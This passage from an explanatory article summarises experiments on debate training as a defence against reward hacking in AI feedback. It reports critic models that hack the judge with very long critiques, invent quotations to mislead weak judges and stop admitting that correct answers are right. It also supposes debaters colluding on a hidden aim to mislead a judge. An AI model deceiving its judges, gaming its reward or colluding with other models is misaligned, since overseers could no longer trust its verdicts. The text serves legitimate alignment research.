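Part of the delay in reward hacking may simply reflect slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers quartered the *learning rate*, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Only half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems. After the same number of steps, the solver had probably changed less than the one trained without a critic, so it had less opportunity to learn reward hacks. The higher peak is harder to explain by slower learning.

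Training did not make the critic honest. When instructed to confirm correct solutions, it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because a concession earned it nothing. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of the problems. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by impressing the judge with very long critiques. Kenton and colleagues avoided this with limits of up to 150 words, and think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. A short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error, so the limit could also weaken the honest objections that debate relies on.

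### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, which made it much easier to exploit. The critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Allowing the solver a rebuttal raised its accuracy considerably, close to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

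This qualifies the earlier finding that AI judges get most of the benefit of a debate from the first critique. Those critics were trying to give correct verdicts, so the judge seldom needed to hear a rebuttal. When a critic has learned to bluff in training, the judge does need one, at least if it can't detect the bluff alone.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training soon taught it to ignore the instruction, because correct answers won more often. Accuracy then peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs, both with and without a critic. This supports the claim that it is harder to win by lying, at least in mathematics. However, Kenton and colleagues describe it as a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may not stop as easily as one that was only told to.

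In another experiment relevant to whether judges can recognise a good objection, researchers rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether that meant confirming a solution or refuting it. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. But it learned to convince the judge only slowly, perhaps because the judge rarely changed its mind or gave verdicts too erratic to learn from. Elasky's experiments had suggested that a critic must know more than the judge, but in this experiment the critic's knowledge was not enough to persuade the judge.

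### A better solver or a better verdict

In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they can tolerate a critic that lies because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the truth. An unfair critic may even help by forcing the solver to write solutions that survive any attack. They still regard the critic's tricks as one of the method's main drawbacks.

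The accountant, by contrast, has to decide from the debate in front of her whether the ground will carry the machinery. A critic that objects to every answer with equal conviction gives her no reason to change her mind, unless she can tell which objections are sound. Debate training could therefore make a model's answers more trustworthy while making the critic less useful to anyone who listens to it.

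Brown-Cohen and Kenton also suspect that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. That would include a human judge or a model that imitates one. Human judges avoided some of the AI judges' faults in Khan's experiment, but the debaters there had not been trained to find what persuades people. A second debater would not necessarily protect the judge if the models already shared a hidden aim, because they could cooperate to mislead her. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to do that.
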